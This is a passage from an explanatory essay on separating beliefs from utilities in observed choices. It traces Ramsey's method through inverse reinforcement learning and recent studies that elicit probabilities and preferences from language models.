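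One solution is to assume that we know the reward for one action in every situation, but if we get those rewards wrong, all the others will be distorted. A better solution is to observe the agent in more than one environment. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that rewards are identifiable up to a constant if we observe the agent in two environments that work differently enough. We still have to know the agent's beliefs about both environments.

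Other researchers assume the reward and infer the belief. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues examined where professional tennis players aim their serves. If a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, researchers can infer from his choices how he thinks each direction affects his chances, provided that his beliefs have a fairly simple form. This reward is a more plausible assumption than Preston and Baratta's linear utility, because the rules define what counts as winning. But if a server were also saving his best serve for later in the match, researchers using this method would mistake his restraint for a belief that the serve doesn't work well.

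*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring both beliefs and utilities. It concerns people who decide how much information to gather before choosing, and allows their initial beliefs to be wrong and unknown to the researcher. In its benchmark case, with no hidden differences between people, the researcher can identify some of the utilities without knowing those beliefs, but only certain features of the rest. If all the utilities were known, the researcher could identify the initial beliefs too. This follows the order of Ramsey's method, utilities before beliefs, but the utility step is incomplete.

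An observer who can't identify a single combination of beliefs and rewards may still be able to narrow the possibilities. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's picture of the world as only partly identifiable from its behaviour, so belief can be measured only within limits. It examines which actions the agent might take in a new situation, given that uncertainty.

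*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends the use of tasks with known rewards. It proposes training a program to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind them. The program doesn't have to state what the agent believes, so the method doesn't measure beliefs or ask about them. If people later make different kinds of mistakes from those in the training examples, the program may infer the wrong rewards.

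### Language models' probabilities and utilities

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models. They can offer a model choices, as the Stanford team did with students, and can also read the probability the model gives to each possible answer.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses these probabilities to estimate utilities, and checks for bias towards one of the options' labels. If a model is indifferent between two options and doesn't favour whichever comes first, it should give each label a probability of one half. A model that fails this check favours one label, like the students who preferred to win on heads. The check resembles the swap test, but it doesn't measure the model's subjective probability for any event.

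*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits utilities to the choices of seven language models between pairs of outcomes. The outcomes concern religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 percent for every model and topic. This is far better than the 71 percent that Davidson and Suppes managed with records. However, predicting more choices between the same kind of outcomes is easier than predicting choices between new gambles, and choices between outcomes alone don't yield degrees of belief. As the paper's title suggests, preferences measured this way also may not act as incentives when a model has a task to do.

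Another approach is to ask the model for its belief. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), a language model reads clinical evidence, makes a decision and separately states the probability that the patient has the condition. The researchers take this number as the model's belief and calculate its utilities from its decisions.

The inferred utilities depend heavily on the stated probability. Suppose a model is indifferent between treating and not treating a patient, and it gives the disease a probability of 0.2. If its decision reflects that probability, its utilities must make a missed disease four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If its decision reflects a probability of 0.4 instead, the ratio is only 1.5. The researchers tried other ways of asking and added noise to the answers, and report that their results did not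 change significantly. This suggests that the wording of the question matters little, but all the answers could still differ from whatever guides the model's decisions.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) formulates tests that compare the probability a model reports with its behaviour, to see whether the reported probability explains its actions. For instance, if the reported probability is really the model's belief, the model should treat two patients equally often when it reports the same probability for both and the stakes are the same. Ramsey would probably have accepted this check, since he defined the degree of a belief by its effect on action.

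*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) offers a way to measure a model's beliefs from its choices. The method combines choices that depend on uncertain events with choices between lotteries whose odds the researcher states. Of the model's beliefs and utilities, only the utilities affect the lotteries' expected value, so the lotteries help separate the two.

Suppose a model ranks three outcomes A, B and C from best to worst, and we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. The model is indifferent between B for certain and "A if it rains, C if not". Then u(B) equals its degree of belief in rain, but we don't yet know either value. If the model is also indifferent between B and a lottery with a 60 percent chance of A and a 40 percent chance of C, both values are 0.6.

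This method measures the model's belief in the uncertain events but, as Mosteller and Nogee did, assumes that belief in the lottery outcomes matches the stated odds. A model given "60 percent" may not weight the outcome by 0.6. The method also assumes that the model responds equally reliably to differences in expected utility whether or not the odds are stated. The paper mentions a version without that assumption but doesn't pursue it. Stated odds also can't rule out utility that depends on the event, as the example of Anscombe and Aumann's lotteries showed.

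### How much of this is Ramsey's method

Several of these methods have Ramsey's structure. The researcher finds or creates a situation in which one unknown is fixed, uses it to measure the other, and then returns to the remaining cases of the first:

| Method | What is fixed first | Grounds for treating it as known | What is found next | What is found last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey | A belief of one half | The person doesn't mind swapping the prizes | Utilities | Other beliefs |
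| Reddy and colleagues | Goals in the training tasks | The researcher sets them | Beliefs about the controls | Goals in new tasks |
| *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* | Odds of the lotteries | The researcher states them | Utilities | Beliefs about uncertain events |

Ramsey is a precursor to these studies only in the sense that he solved a similar problem earlier. The resemblance doesn't show that he influenced them. The 2011 and 2017 food-truck papers don't cite him or the Stanford experiments, and neither do Reddy and colleagues. The 2017 paper refers to von Neumann and Morgenstern for expected utility.

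The two methods also fix the first unknown differently. Ramsey's subject shows by her own choices that she half believes the proposition, provided that it is ethically neutral, whereas the Lunar Lander researchers assume that a player wants what he was told to aim for. If he preferred flying around to landing, they would mistake his enjoyment for a false belief about the game. Their method is closer here to Preston and Baratta's, which also began by assuming what people wanted.

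Ramsey and the Stanford team could also design each choice to isolate one unknown, while an observer has to wait for a revealing situation, such as the notice about the café. But the observer doesn't need to explain any gambles, and can't change a person's opinion by proposing a bet. A person who doesn't know that her beliefs are being measured also has no reason to misrepresent them.

Finally, Ramsey's axioms are exact, whereas joint inference relies on priors and a model of noise. If someone's choices don't satisfy the axioms, Ramsey's method can fail visibly, as it did for four of the nineteen Stanford students. Bayes' rule gives an answer for almost any behaviour, because a noisy chooser might do anything. In five of the food-truck scenarios, the student took a route that wouldn't have made sense under any beliefs or desires. The model still inferred beliefs and desires for him, and in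 the 2011 analysis these scenarios accounted for most of the largest differences between its inferences and the participants' judgements.

Researchers can expose a bad model by using it to predict new behaviour, much as the Stanford team used their cross-checks. But this doesn't help when two explanations predict the same behaviour. If the woman likes only the walk, she is equally likely to go whether or not she thinks the café is open. The two explanations began equally probable and were still equally probable after the second day. Watching more walks wouldn't change that unless we found a situation in which her belief about the café affected what she did.
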